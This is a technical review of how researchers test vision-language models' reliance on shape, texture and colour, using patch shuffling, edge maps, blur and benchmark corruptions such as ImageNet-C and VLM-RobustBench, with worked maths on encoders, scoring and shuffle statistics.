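# Testing vision-language models with shuffled patches and edge maps

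## Vision-language models and the visual cues in a picture

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes both pictures and text as input. Some VLMs measure how well a phrase matches a picture, and others write answers to questions about a picture. Both kinds recognise everyday objects in ordinary photographs. To find out what this recognition depends on, researchers remove one kind of visual information, or cue, from the photographs and count how many objects a model still names correctly.

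Cutting a photograph of a cat asleep on a sofa into a 4×4 grid of squares and shuffling them preserves the fur, the cat's colours and the weave of the cushions, but destroys the cat's outline. An ear might end up next to a sofa leg and the tail in a top corner. An edge map of the original photograph keeps only the lines where one thing ends and another begins, so it shows the cat's outline without any fur or colour.

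Suppose a model names the cat in the shuffled picture but fails on the edge map. The model may identify cats by their fur and make little use of their shape. Or perhaps its training data included very few line drawings, and it would do poorly on any of them. A third possibility is that the part of the model that processes the picture extracted enough information to identify a cat, but the part that writes the answer didn't produce the word. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how a VLM works, how researchers score it, and what each alteration removes from the picture.

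In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues claimed that image classifiers favour texture, whereas people favour shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) have since disputed this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) interpret a comparison of edge maps and shuffled patches as a sign that today's VLMs also favour texture. If they are right, a VLM may fail on familiar objects whose surfaces look unfamiliar.

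### From a picture to image tokens

A VLM that answers in words usually has three parts. A visual encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), a projection converts those vectors into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. Older systems often used an encoder that first looked for objects and produced one vector for each, according to the VLM textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026). The models in this field mostly use encoders that cut the whole picture into small squares, regardless of what the squares contain.

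The standard design is the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced. It divides a picture $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide into squares $P$ pixels on a side, which gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

squares. A picture of 224×224 pixels with $P = 16$ yields 196 of them. Each square holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a trained linear map turns these into a vector of fixed length. That vector, which represents one small region of the picture, is an image token. The encoder's squares are much smaller than the squares in the shuffled cat: a 4×4 shuffle of the same picture moves blocks 56 pixels wide.

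The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention, which updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the others. Self-attention alone does not use the order of the tokens, so each token would get the same update if they arrived in a different order. To indicate where each token came from, Dosovitskiy and colleagues add a learned vector for its position in the sequence. At the start of training, these position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn from pictures which positions are side by side and which are one above the other.

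Without position information, an encoder would treat a shuffled picture exactly like the original if the cuts followed the boundaries of the squares it divides pictures into, because the tokens would be the same, only in a different order. Position information makes the difference detectable, but how much a model uses that difference depends on what training rewarded.

Position matters again when the tokens reach the language model, which handles text as a single sequence of words. *Mr3D-VL* (2026), a paper on medical scans, describes a family of designs that flatten picture and text into one sequence. Other designs keep track of rows and columns. In Qwen2.5-VL, as *Qwen-3D* (2026) explains, each token has a position in time, height and width. For a word, all three numbers are equal, so the scheme reduces to ordinary word order.

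Before the first layer of self-attention, an image token describes only its own square of the picture. *ConvCue* (2026) points out that afterwards a token still corresponds to a place in the picture but may also carry context that the encoder gathered elsewhere. For example, the token at the cat's ear may hold information about the sofa.

### The projection and the written answer

LLaVA, an open model that recurs throughout this literature, has about the simplest projection possible. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, multiply the encoder's output $Z_v$ by a trained matrix $W$:

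$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

The results have the same length as the vectors by which the language model represents words, so the model can process them alongside the words of the question. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the sizes for the later LLaVA-1.5: 576 image tokens, which the projection expands from 1,024 values each to 5,120. (A picture of 336×336 pixels contains 24 × 24 = 576 squares of 14 pixels.) The language model then writes its answer one text token at a time, each depending on the picture, the question and the answer so far:

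$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{picture}, \text{question}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid \text{picture}, \text{question}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th text token of the answer and $L$ is the answer's length.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they adjusted only the projection matrix, using captioned pictures. In the second, they adjusted both the matrix and the language model, using questions and answers about pictures. They did not change the visual encoder in either stage. So if the encoder drops a detail of the cat's outline, later parts of the model cannot recover it from the picture, though the language model may still produce a good guess from what remains.

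Many designs also reduce the number of tokens. Gemma 3 cuts an 896×896 picture into 4,096 squares and averages neighbouring representations to leave 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network that compresses each 2×2 block of features into one token. Both methods keep a coarser version of the grid.

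*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) places a small transformer called a Q-Former between the encoder and the language model. The Q-Former starts from a fixed set of learned vectors, called queries, and each query gathers information from the whole picture rather than from a single square of the grid. *BLIP-2* (2023), the model on which InstructBLIP builds, uses 32 queries of 768 values each. InstructBLIP also feeds the text of the question into the Q-Former, so the information it extracts about the cat can change with the question.

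### Matching models and answering models

CLIP compares pictures with texts but has no language model to generate text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts from the internet. One encoder turns the picture into a vector, and a separate encoder does the same for the text. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and adjusts the encoders to raise the similarity of the vectors in the $N$ true pairings and lower it in the $N^2 - N$ false ones. Because the model learns from this contrast, researchers call CLIP and its relatives contrastive models. LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which produce text, are generative models.

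The two kinds of model overlap, because LLaVA uses CLIP's visual encoder. When CLIP and LLaVA disagree about the cat, their visual features can be much the same, so the cause may lie in how each model turns those features into an answer.

### Three ways of scoring recognition

With CLIP, scoring means matching a picture to class names. The researcher writes a phrase for each candidate class, commonly of the form "A photo of a cat", and the text encoder converts each phrase into a vector. The class whose vector is most similar to the picture's vector wins. If $v$ is the vector for the picture and $t_k$ the vector for class $k$, CLIP gives class $k$ the probability

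$$p(k) = \frac{\exp(s \cdot \cos(v, t_k))}{\sum_j \exp(s \cdot \cos(v, t_j))}$$

where the cosine measures how nearly two vectors point the same way and $s$ is a scale learned in training. The wording of the phrases matters. Radford and colleagues give the case of "boxer", which in a list of pets is a breed of dog, but which a text encoder without that context could just as well place among athletes. A full sentence also resembles the captions on which CLIP trained more closely than a bare noun does.

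A generative model gets a question, usually with a list of choices. Chandhok and colleagues asked LLaVA for the central object in the picture, listed the classes, and added the instruction "Make sure to answer in one word". They left that instruction out for InstructBLIP because it made the answers worse. A program then compared the written reply with the class names, allowing for differences in punctuation, capitals and phrasing. For multiple-choice questions, Dai and colleagues instead compute the probability InstructBLIP assigns to each candidate answer and take the most probable one. Their method doesn't involve interpreting a free-form reply, so "InstructBLIP's accuracy" can refer to two different quantities.

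The answer choices also affect the difficulty. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) compares three set-ups: four options, a list of all 1,000 classes in a dataset, and no list. With no list, a text encoder matches the model's free answer to the nearest class name. Random guessing is right 25% of the time with four options and 0.1% of the time with 1,000. With four options, the difficulty also depends on how similar the wrong options are to the right one. A model that has recognized only that the picture shows a furry animal will choose "cat" over a bus, a bottle and a boat, but may well miss it among a fox, a rabbit and a small dog.

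A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal features, without changing the model, to test what those features contain independently of the written answer. Chandhok and colleagues average the vectors for each picture into one and fit a logistic regression, which learns a set of weights for each class and picks the class with the highest weighted sum. They do this after the visual encoder, after the projection, and at the output of the language model. If a probe on the encoder's features identifies the cat but the written answer is wrong, the encoder's features contained the information and the error arose later in the model.

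A probe learns from labelled examples, so it could in principle supply knowledge that the model lacks. To check for this, Chandhok and colleagues trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, where a good score would have suggested that the probe, rather than the features, was responsible. Averaging the tokens also discards their positions, so a probe trained on the average can use the arrangement of an object's parts only if the encoder has already captured that arrangement in the tokens. Even a successful probe shows only that a simple classifier can read the information, not that the language model does.

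Matching and probing are mathematically similar. As Radford and colleagues note, CLIP's comparison with class names is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. A probe is also a linear classifier, but it learns its weights from labelled pictures. A probe can therefore score higher than class names on the same encoder features.

### The cues

Burgert and colleagues define shape as the information in spatial arrangement and structural contours, and they divide it by scale into global and local shape. Global shape is the overall outline of an object and the arrangement of its parts. It is decisive for recognising a coat hanger, because hangers may be wire, wood or plastic in any colour. Local shape consists of contours and parts small enough to fit within one region of the picture, such as the tines that distinguish a fork from a spoon with the same handle, metal and length.

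Texture is repeated or fine surface detail. The loops in a white towel distinguish it from a white bedsheet folded to the same size and shape. Colour distinguishes a ripe lemon from a lime of similar size. Background context is everything around the object, and it becomes decisive when the object itself shows very little detail. For example, a white speck is probably a boat if it is on a lake and a sheep if it is on a hillside.

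With the cat, all of these cues point to the same answer, so an ordinary photograph reveals little about which of them a model uses. Altering the photograph would show this if each alteration removed only one cue, but the cues overlap. Background, for example, isn't separate from the other cues, since the sofa has its own shape, texture and colour. Burgert and colleagues raise a related objection to the pictures behind the 2019 claim, which combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. They object that the supposed texture also included colour and pieces of contour.

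A picture of a zebra shows why texture, contours and global shape are hard to separate. The stripes repeat across the body, which makes them texture, but each stripe also has two sharp borders, which are contours. A method that draws a line wherever brightness changes abruptly will draw nearly every stripe, so the edge map can keep much of the texture it should remove. The stripes also bend around the belly and narrow towards the legs, so they carry some of the animal's global shape. Shuffling the picture preserves the stripes inside each square but breaks them at the cuts, which creates edges that were not in the original.

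## Corruptions that imitate the world and transformations that remove a cue

Researchers damage pictures for two different reasons, and they tend to call both kinds of study tests of robustness. One reason is to check whether a model will work in real conditions. A company that puts a VLM in a car needs to know whether the model will still detect a cat on the road when snow has stuck to the camera, so it tests with pictures like the ones its cameras will take in winter. The other reason is to find out which cues a model uses. To learn whether it recognises cats by their fur or their outline, a researcher needs pictures that differ from the originals in a single cue, whether or not a camera would ever take them.

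Ordinary corruptions, such as snow on the camera, imitate damage that happens to real pictures. Diagnostic transformations, such as patch shuffling and edge maps, are meant to remove one cue and keep the others. Good results on ordinary corruptions reveal little about which cues a model uses. A model that recognized cats only by their fur might still recognize them in fog, at dusk or through a dirty lens as long as some fur showed, but fail on a well-lit picture of a hairless cat.

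### ImageNet-C and its averaged error

Many tests of ordinary corruption follow ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built for image classifiers in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They used a computer program to damage photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The damage falls into four families: noise, blur, weather (such as snow, frost and fog) and digital damage (such as pixelation and JPEG compression). Each of the fifteen kinds of damage comes in five severities, for a total of 75 corruptions (*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast this damage with adversarial changes, which an attacker computes to make a model fail as badly as possible.

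The score compares a model's errors with those of a reference model, for which they used AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. For corruption $c$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{ref}}_{c,s}}$$

where $E_{c,s}$ is the share of pictures the model gets wrong at severity $s$, and $E^{\text{ref}}_{c,s}$ is the same share for the reference. The average over all corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Dividing by the reference keeps the hardest kinds of damage from dominating the average. If a model gets 60% of snowy pictures wrong and AlexNet gets 80% wrong, the model's score on snow is 75%.

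Classifiers improved a great deal between AlexNet and the later ResNets, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible changes in relative robustness, meaning how much accuracy the classifiers lost when images were corrupted. They hoped future networks would "not rely on spurious correlations or cues inessential to the object's class". The mCE can't show whether networks have stopped relying on such cues. A network may get better at noisy pictures because its training included similar noise, and still recognise cats by the same cues.

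*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) still uses this design, applying the same four families to questions for VLMs. *R-Bench* (2024) models real-world damage along the whole path from the camera to the model, so it defines each corruption by its cause rather than its effect on a cue.

### LLaVA on damaged pictures

*Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* (Usama, Asim and colleagues, 2025) applied nineteen ImageNet-C corruptions, at all five severities, to the images in two existing question sets. TextVQA questions require reading words or numbers in a picture, such as the year on a calendar. GQA questions concern objects, their attributes and their positions. The corrupted versions, TextVQA-C and GQA-C, contain 5,000 and 12,578 examples. The paper tested only LLaVA-1.5, whose accuracy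 at the highest severity was roughly as follows.

| Damage at severity 5 | TextVQA-C (%) | GQA-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original pictures) | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 45 |
| Elastic distortion | 51.6 | 49.3 |
| Glass blur | 56 | just under 50 |
| Impulse noise | 53 | 50 |
| Contrast | 51.6 | 52.7 |
| Frost | 53 | 53 |

Pixelation averages the picture over square blocks, which removes fine surface detail, while elastic distortion bends outlines. On GQA-C, pixelation lowered LLaVA's score by 17.5 points and elastic distortion lowered it by 13.2. This difference doesn't show that LLaVA relies on texture more than shape, because the two severity scales are unrelated and pixelation at severity 5 may simply be a stronger corruption. Any comparison of drops has this problem of matching strengths. Pixelation also removes some shape information, because it destroys small contours such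 as whiskers.

Usama and colleagues' conclusions don't always match their results. They name frost and impulse noise as the corruptions that most affect questions about objects, but LLaVA did worse under pixelation and elastic distortion than under either. They also list glass blur among the worst corruptions for reading text, although it lowered scores on that task by only about 1.5 points.

Usama and colleagues explain their results by arguing that self-attention averages over the picture, so the encoder favours coarse patterns over fine detail. Their experiment wasn't designed to test this claim about cues. If the claim is right, pixelation should do little harm, because it removes fine detail. They attribute the harm it did partly to the new edges between blocks, which may be right, but they didn't test the edges separately.

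### VLM-RobustBench and visual gain

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested newer models and many more kinds of damage in *VLM-RobustBench*. Their main comparison covers nine models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. They separately tested two more Qwen models that reason at length before answering. They used 42 kinds of damage at three severities each, plus seven changes without severity levels, such as turning the picture upside down, for 133 settings. The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions with ten choices each.

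How bad a picture looked was a poor guide to how much accuracy a model lost. Heavy JPEG compression lowered accuracy on MMBench by an average of 0.3 points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for the InternVL models. The mildest setting of glass blur, which moves pixels within a small neighbourhood to create an effect like frosted glass, lowered the nine models' accuracy by 8.1 points. The largest drops came from heavy upsampling (26 to 34 points), which enlarges a picture and fills in the new pixels by interpolation, and heavy elastic distortion (23 to 29 points).

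Saxena and colleagues describe the models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They mean that the models tolerate photometric damage, which alters the brightness, colour or graininess of pixels in place, better than spatial damage, which moves or resamples pixels. They infer that VLMs rely heavily on spatial consistency. If this is a claim about cues, it would fit badly with the view that VLMs rely on texture, because moving pixels mostly disrupts shape.

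The pattern has exceptions, though. Inverting the colours moves no pixels, yet it lowered the score on MMBench by 10.1 points. Heavy shot noise, the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points. Enlarging a picture removes no cue if the whole enlarged picture reaches the model, because every outline keeps its proportions. Saxena and colleagues suspect that interpolation changes the fine statistics of the small squares a Vision Transformer takes in, so the model's learned features no longer fit them. If so, the models lose accuracy because the input is unfamiliar.

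Glass blur did less harm as it got stronger. The Qwen models lost 7.0 points at the low setting, 5.6 at the middle and 4.1 at the high. The listed settings vary only the width of the blur, not how far the pixels move, so a stronger setting may just smooth over the scrambled pixels.

The mCE does little to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy here. Qwen3-VL-30B's low mCE on MMBench (62.9%, with Gemma as the reference) mostly reflects its higher accuracy on undamaged pictures, where it already makes only 63% as many errors as Gemma (9.3% against 14.7%).

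A more useful measure starts from the fact that a model can answer some questions without looking, from the wording and the choices alone. Saxena and colleagues remove the picture entirely and define visual gain as

$$\text{VG} = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no picture}}$$

They then divide each drop by the visual gain to get the share of the picture's contribution lost to the damage. Qwen3-VL-4B answers 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with pictures and 40.2% without, a visual gain of 48.2 points. Mild glass blur lowers its score by 7.0 points, or about 15% of that gain. On MMMU-Pro its visual gain is only 7.1 points, and heavy elastic distortion lowers its score by 7.4, so the model does slightly worse with a distorted picture than with none.

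That ratio is uncertain because 7.1 points on 532 questions is about 38 answers. The same model also did better, on average, with damaged MMMU-Pro pictures than with clean ones. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also reports that degrading a picture can improve performance, so it is hard to interpret a result in which performance doesn't drop. *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that many test items barely distinguish between models.

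Visual gain measures how much the whole picture contributes to a model's score, so it can't separate shape from texture. It is still worth measuring before testing individual cues, because if removing one cue lowers the score more than removing the whole picture does, the altered picture must be misleading the model as well as depriving it of information.

### Blur, edge detection and elastic distortion

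Some operations can serve either purpose. Cameras often go out of focus, so blur imitates a real fault, but it also removes the texture of a cat's fur while leaving its rough outline and colours. A researcher could use the same blurred cat to test a phone camera's software or to find out whether a model needs texture. The researcher's purpose determines whether the blur counts as an ordinary corruption or a diagnostic transformation, and how to judge whether it is a good blur.

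When a test is meant to predict how a model handles phone photos, artificial blur should resemble real blur. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025) checked this for motion blur in the appendix to *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, which presents a benchmark with forty kinds of corruption. They used FID, which measures how far apart two sets of pictures are in a network's features. The artificially blurred pictures had an FID of 15.9 from the really blurred ones, compared with 22.9 for the sharp pictures, so the imitation was fairly good but not exact. A test of texture depends instead on how much texture, such as fur, the blur removes and whether the contours survive. Blur can remove the tines of a fork along with the scratches on its handle, so a drop in accuracy on blurred forks could come from the loss of local shape rather than texture.

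The same benchmark's group of "texture-changing" corruptions includes both edge detection and sharpening. Edge detection looks out of place among them because camera faults don't turn photographs into line drawings. Qiu and colleagues group the operations by how a program computes them, and these two both use changes in brightness across the whole picture. But their effects on texture are nearly opposite. Sharpening exaggerates a cat's fur, while edge detection removes much of it, along with the colour.

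On a reduced version of the benchmark, eleven models averaged 65.0% on clean pictures, 56.7% under texture-changing corruptions and 59.3% under shape-altering ones, which distort separate regions of the picture. The 2.6-point gap is weak evidence about texture and shape, because the texture average mixes pictures with too much texture and pictures with too little. The corruptions also differ in strength. Where a setting had no natural upper limit, Qiu and colleagues chose the highest value at which people could still recognise the picture, which is sensible for a test of robustness but doesn't equalise how much of each cue is missing. A later paper, *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2026), sorts corruptions by whether they damage shape or texture in order to repair wrong answers.

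Elastic distortion is in ImageNet-C, but it resembles a diagnostic transformation more than snow or fog does. Usama and colleagues note that it began as a way to vary training images. It moves pixels smoothly, so neighbouring pixels mostly stay close together, and a cat's fur still looks like fur while its outline bends. That makes it a plausible test of shape, but it doesn't remove the shape entirely, since the distorted cat still has two ears above its face. A model that does well on these images may be using texture, or it may recognise shapes even when they are bent.

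### Four requirements for a diagnostic transformation

A diagnostic transformation should remove the target cue, leave the other cues intact, add nothing new, and have an adjustable strength. No transformation of a real photograph meets all four requirements exactly. A photograph records only how much light of each colour reached each point. A dark band on a cat's side may be a stripe in its fur or a shadow in a fold of its body, and it may be impossible to tell which from the pixel values alone. In a computer-made scene, a researcher could recolour the cat's fur without changing its shape. In a photograph, changing one cue usually disturbs the others, as with the zebra's stripes.

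Converting a picture to greyscale is one of the cleanest ways to remove a cue, because it takes away all hue and leaves most contours and surface patterns in place. In VLM-RobustBench, it lowered the nine models' performance on MMBench by 3.2 points. It can still damage shape, since red berries among green leaves lose their outlines if the red and the green turn into the same grey.

Adding nothing new is harder still, because something has to fill the place of whatever the researcher takes out. A black rectangle over the cat's face removes the face but adds four straight edges. Pixelation adds the borders of its blocks. A transformation can also make a picture unfamiliar without adding any visible mark. Turning a picture upside down preserves the fur, the colours and the outline, yet it lowered scores on MMBench by 10.3 points. Part of that drop may occur because turning a picture over changes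 the right answer to a question about which object is higher. A change that preserves every cue is therefore a useful control, since it gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a model loses just because a picture looks strange.

An adjustable strength lets a researcher check whether accuracy falls as the cue fades. This is again easiest with colour. Saxena and colleagues reduce saturation to a half, a tenth and then zero. Texture has no such clean scale. A light blur removes the finest hairs in the cat's fur, and a stronger one also removes the whiskers. A blur strong enough to hide a tabby's broad stripes has probably removed the tips of the ears too.

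## Patch shuffling

Patch shuffling breaks up shape but preserves fine texture, roughly the opposite of what blurring does. Its strength depends only on the number of squares along each side of the grid, so a researcher can increase it in steps. However, a finer grid also changes which cues are removed.

### Cutting and reassembling the picture

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Resize the picture, cropping it if necessary, to a square $W$ pixels on a side. A common size is 224.
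2. Choose a grid size $n$, cut the picture into $n^2$ squares of width $W/n$, and number them row by row from the top left.
3. Draw a random permutation $\pi$ of those numbers, with every order equally likely.
4. Build a new picture by putting square $\pi(i)$ in place $i$. The squares keep their size, stay upright and meet without gaps.

Since 224 isn't divisible by 3 or 6, a program has to resize the picture slightly (to 225 or 222 pixels, say) or trim a strip from it. Researchers also have to choose whether to give each picture its own permutation. If they use one order for all pictures, that order may happen to be an easy or a hard one. If a network also trains on pictures shuffled in that order, it can learn where each part ends up and use the arrangement as a cue again.

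A 4×4 grid can be shuffled into 16!, or about 21 trillion, orders. On average, a random shuffle leaves one square in its original place, whatever the grid size.

To see how thoroughly a shuffle breaks up a picture, count the joins between neighbouring squares. The grid has $n(n-1)$ side-by-side pairs and as many pairs with one square above the other, so $2n(n-1)$ in total. Take one side-by-side pair. After the shuffle, its left-hand square is equally likely to be in any of $n^2$ places, and its right-hand square in any of the $n^2-1$ others. In $n(n-1)$ of these combinations the two squares are side by side again in the right order. The chance that the pair survives is therefore

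$$\frac{n(n-1)}{n^2(n^2-1)} = \frac{1}{n(n+1)}$$

The same holds for a vertical pair, so the average number of surviving pairs is

$$2n(n-1) \cdot \frac{1}{n(n+1)} = \frac{2(n-1)}{n+1}$$

For a picture 224 pixels wide, this gives the following values. The last column is the share of pixels directly beside a cut.

| $n$ | Width of a square (pixels) | Squares | Neighbouring pairs | Surviving pairs, on average | Pixels beside a cut |
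|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.7 | 9 | 12 | 1.0 | 3.5% |
| 4 | 56 | 16 | 24 | 1.2 | 5.3% |
| 6 | 37.3 | 36 | 60 | 1.4 | 8.7% |
| 28 | 8 | 784 | 1,512 | 1.9 | 42.4% |

A 4×4 shuffle already breaks 95% of the joins, and a 28×28 shuffle breaks 99.9%. Over the same range, the intact pieces shrink from 56 pixels wide to 8. So beyond the first few steps, raising $n$ mostly removes local shape and eventually texture.

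### What the squares keep

A shuffled picture contains the same pixels as the original, so its average colour, colour histogram and every other statistic that ignores position stay the same. Fur, contours and small parts also stay unchanged within each square. At $n = 4$, a square can hold a cat's eye and ear, or its whole face if the cat is small enough. A square can also hold a whole wheel, which may be enough for a model to pick "bicycle" from a short list.

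Shuffling also doesn't strictly destroy the outline, since a patient person could reassemble the picture by matching the patch borders. A model might do some of this where a strong contour crosses a cut, so a correct answer on a shuffled picture doesn't prove that the model answered without using global shape.

How much shape a shuffle removes depends on the size of the object. A face 28 pixels wide, placed at random in the picture, falls entirely within one square about half the time at $n = 3$, a third of the time at $n = 4$ and less than a tenth of the time at $n = 6$. When it does, the shuffle moves the face without changing it, so a model that recognises faces purely by their shape will recognise it as well as before.

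Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so the effect of shuffling depends partly on whether $n$ is odd or even. A 3×3 grid keeps a small central object whole in its middle square, while a 4×4 grid cuts it into four because two of its lines cross at the exact centre. This may partly explain a sharp fall in a model's accuracy between $n = 3$ and $n = 4$.

A small drop in accuracy on close-ups is weak evidence about whether the model relies on outlines. When a cat fills the frame, all sixteen squares show some of it, so the model has sixteen chances to find a recognizable part. Much of the outline is also outside the frame before the shuffle, so there is less of it to disrupt.

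The wording of the prompt can also cause scoring errors. Chandhok and colleagues asked LLaVA to name the central object. In a 4×4 shuffle, the four squares around the centre may come from anywhere in the original image, so the middle may show a piece of sofa and a piece of wall. A model that answers "sofa" has followed the instruction, but the program will mark it wrong if the original image is labelled with a different object.

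Texture survives only if it is finer than the squares. If a zebra has upright stripes 12 pixels wide, a 56-pixel square holds more than two full repeats of black and white, so the stripes are still visible. At $n = 28$, each square is 8 pixels wide and holds at most one border between black and white, and about a third of the squares are entirely black or entirely white. The shuffle then removes the zebra's texture along with its shape, though a cat's fur, with hairs a pixel or two wide, would still be recognisable.

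Shuffling separates shape from texture only if the patches are wider than one repeat of the texture and narrower than the object. No single grid size meets both conditions for every picture in a large dataset. Even a 6×6 grid may leave a distant boat whole, while a much coarser grid may cut through every blotch on a giraffe's coat in a close-up.

### Seams

Shuffling creates seams where unrelated squares meet. Two pieces of plain sky join almost invisibly, but fur next to a white wall produces a strong, straight edge that the original didn't contain. Real contours also break off at the cuts. A model may lose accuracy because of these artificial edges rather than because the arrangement has gone. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs a control picture that has seams but keeps the original arrangement. Voronoi shuffling cuts along irregular polygons, which changes the direction of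 the seams but doesn't remove them.

The position of the seams also matters for a Vision Transformer. A 4×4 shuffle of a 224-pixel picture cuts it at 56, 112 and 168 pixels in each direction. If the encoder divides the picture into 14-pixel squares, every cut follows a boundary between squares, because 56 is four times 14. The shuffle then reorders the encoder's 256 squares without changing what is inside them. With 16-pixel squares, only the cut at 112 follows a boundary. The others run through the middle of a row or column of squares, so 52 of the 196 squares contain pieces from two or four different places in the original picture.

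When the cuts line up with the encoder's patch boundaries, moving the squares is equivalent to leaving them in place and giving them the wrong position vectors, because self-attention depends on order only through position information. The encoder's first linear map still produces familiar vectors, and the picture becomes strange only when the encoder combines them. If the cuts don't line up, some of the vectors are unusual from the start. The same 4×4 shuffle may therefore disrupt one encoder more than another, which complicates comparisons between models.

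Resizing and merging add to the problem. If a researcher shuffles a picture at 224 pixels and the model enlarges it to 336, interpolation blends the colours across each seam. Gemma 3 averages blocks of its encoder's squares into single tokens, each covering 56×56 pixels of an 896-pixel picture. In a 4×4 shuffle of that picture, the patches are 224 pixels wide and their edges line up with the edges of tokens. In a 28×28 shuffle, the patches are 32 pixels wide, so every token mixes content from several parts of the original picture.

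### Shuffled pictures in research on classifiers

Researchers shuffled image patches to study image classifiers before they used the method on VLMs. In 2019, Zhang and Zhu compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist adversarial changes. The resistant networks lost more accuracy on shuffled images, which Zhang and Zhu took as a sign that such training makes a network rely less on texture and more on shape.

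In the same year, Brendel and Bethge tested BagNets, classifiers that estimate the evidence for each class separately in each small window of a picture and then average the results, ignoring how the windows are arranged. With windows 33 pixels wide, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures, so a high score on ordinary ImageNet pictures doesn't require global shape.

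A BagNet ignores where its windows are in a picture, but shuffling still changes what many of them contain. When a 224-pixel picture is cut into a 4×4 grid, only a quarter of the possible positions for a 33-pixel window avoid every seam between patches. So even a model that makes no use of global shape could lose accuracy on shuffled pictures.

Naseer and colleagues applied the test to Vision Transformers in 2021 and found that these models kept more of their accuracy on shuffled pictures than comparable convolutional networks did. The result matters for VLMs because most of them use Vision Transformers as image encoders.

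All these researchers trained their networks on intact pictures and shuffled only the test pictures. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, shuffled the training pictures too. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to tell which of four image generators had made a picture. Each generator produced 4,000 pictures from the same prompts. When the pictures were intact, the network classified every test picture correctly. For each patch size, Peng and colleagues then trained a new network on shuffled pictures and tested it on others shuffled in the same way.

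| Patch width (pixels) | Grid at an input size of 224 pixels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact picture | – | 100.00 |
| 32 | 7×7 | 99.43 |
| 16 | 14×14 | 97.02 |
| 8 | 28×28 | 92.49 |
| Guessing | – | 25.00 |

These scores measure how much information about the generator a network can extract from small pieces of a picture. They don't show which cues the network trained on intact pictures used, because the new networks were trained on shuffled pictures and could adapt to the seams and learn whatever cues remained. When a VLM is tested on shuffled pictures without such training, its score drops both because the arrangement is lost and because the input is unfamiliar. Training on shuffled pictures removes much of the second effect.

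Small patches are also unusually well suited to identifying a picture's generator. A small network that Peng and colleagues gave only 38 texture measurements identified the generator 99.76% of the time, while a ResNet-50 given silhouettes of the objects did so 59.50% of the time. A generator leaves traces all over a picture, whereas the evidence that an object is a coat hanger lies mostly in the arrangement of a few long contours. High accuracy at identifying generators from shuffled pictures therefore doesn't imply high accuracy at recognizing objects in them.

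The errors increased from 0.57% to 7.51% as the patches shrank. Peng and colleagues conclude that finer shuffling removes useful structure. The seams between patches may also explain some of the increase, since more than two fifths of all pixels lie beside a cut when patches are 8 pixels wide.

### Patch rotation

Patch rotation is a related transformation that leaves every square in its place and turns it about its own centre, usually by a quarter, half or three-quarter turn. Like shuffling, it breaks contours at the cuts. If each square gets one of the four orientations at random, a join stays intact only when both neighbours stay upright, which has a probability of 1/16. At $n = 4$, an average of 1.5 of the 24 joins stay intact, close to the average of 1.2 after a shuffle.

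Patch rotation and patch shuffling differ in what else they preserve. Rotation breaks up the outline but keeps the coarse layout, so the sky is still at the top, the grass is at the bottom, and the blob of ginger fur is on the sofa. But a face within one patch may now be upside down, and horizontal stripes may have become vertical. Shuffling keeps such parts in their original orientation while moving them to new places.

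Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, used both methods on two convolutional networks. The baseline learned from ImageNet in the usual way. The second network also learned to imitate a teacher trained on recordings from an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness and so captures outlines more reliably than surfaces. These are the results with a 4×4 grid, after Kihara and colleagues had retrained both networks with a stronger recipe:

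| Pictures | Baseline (%) | Network with event-camera teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.92 | 70.80 |
| Patch shuffle | 53.82 | 37.48 |
| Patch rotation | 46.54 | 31.61 |

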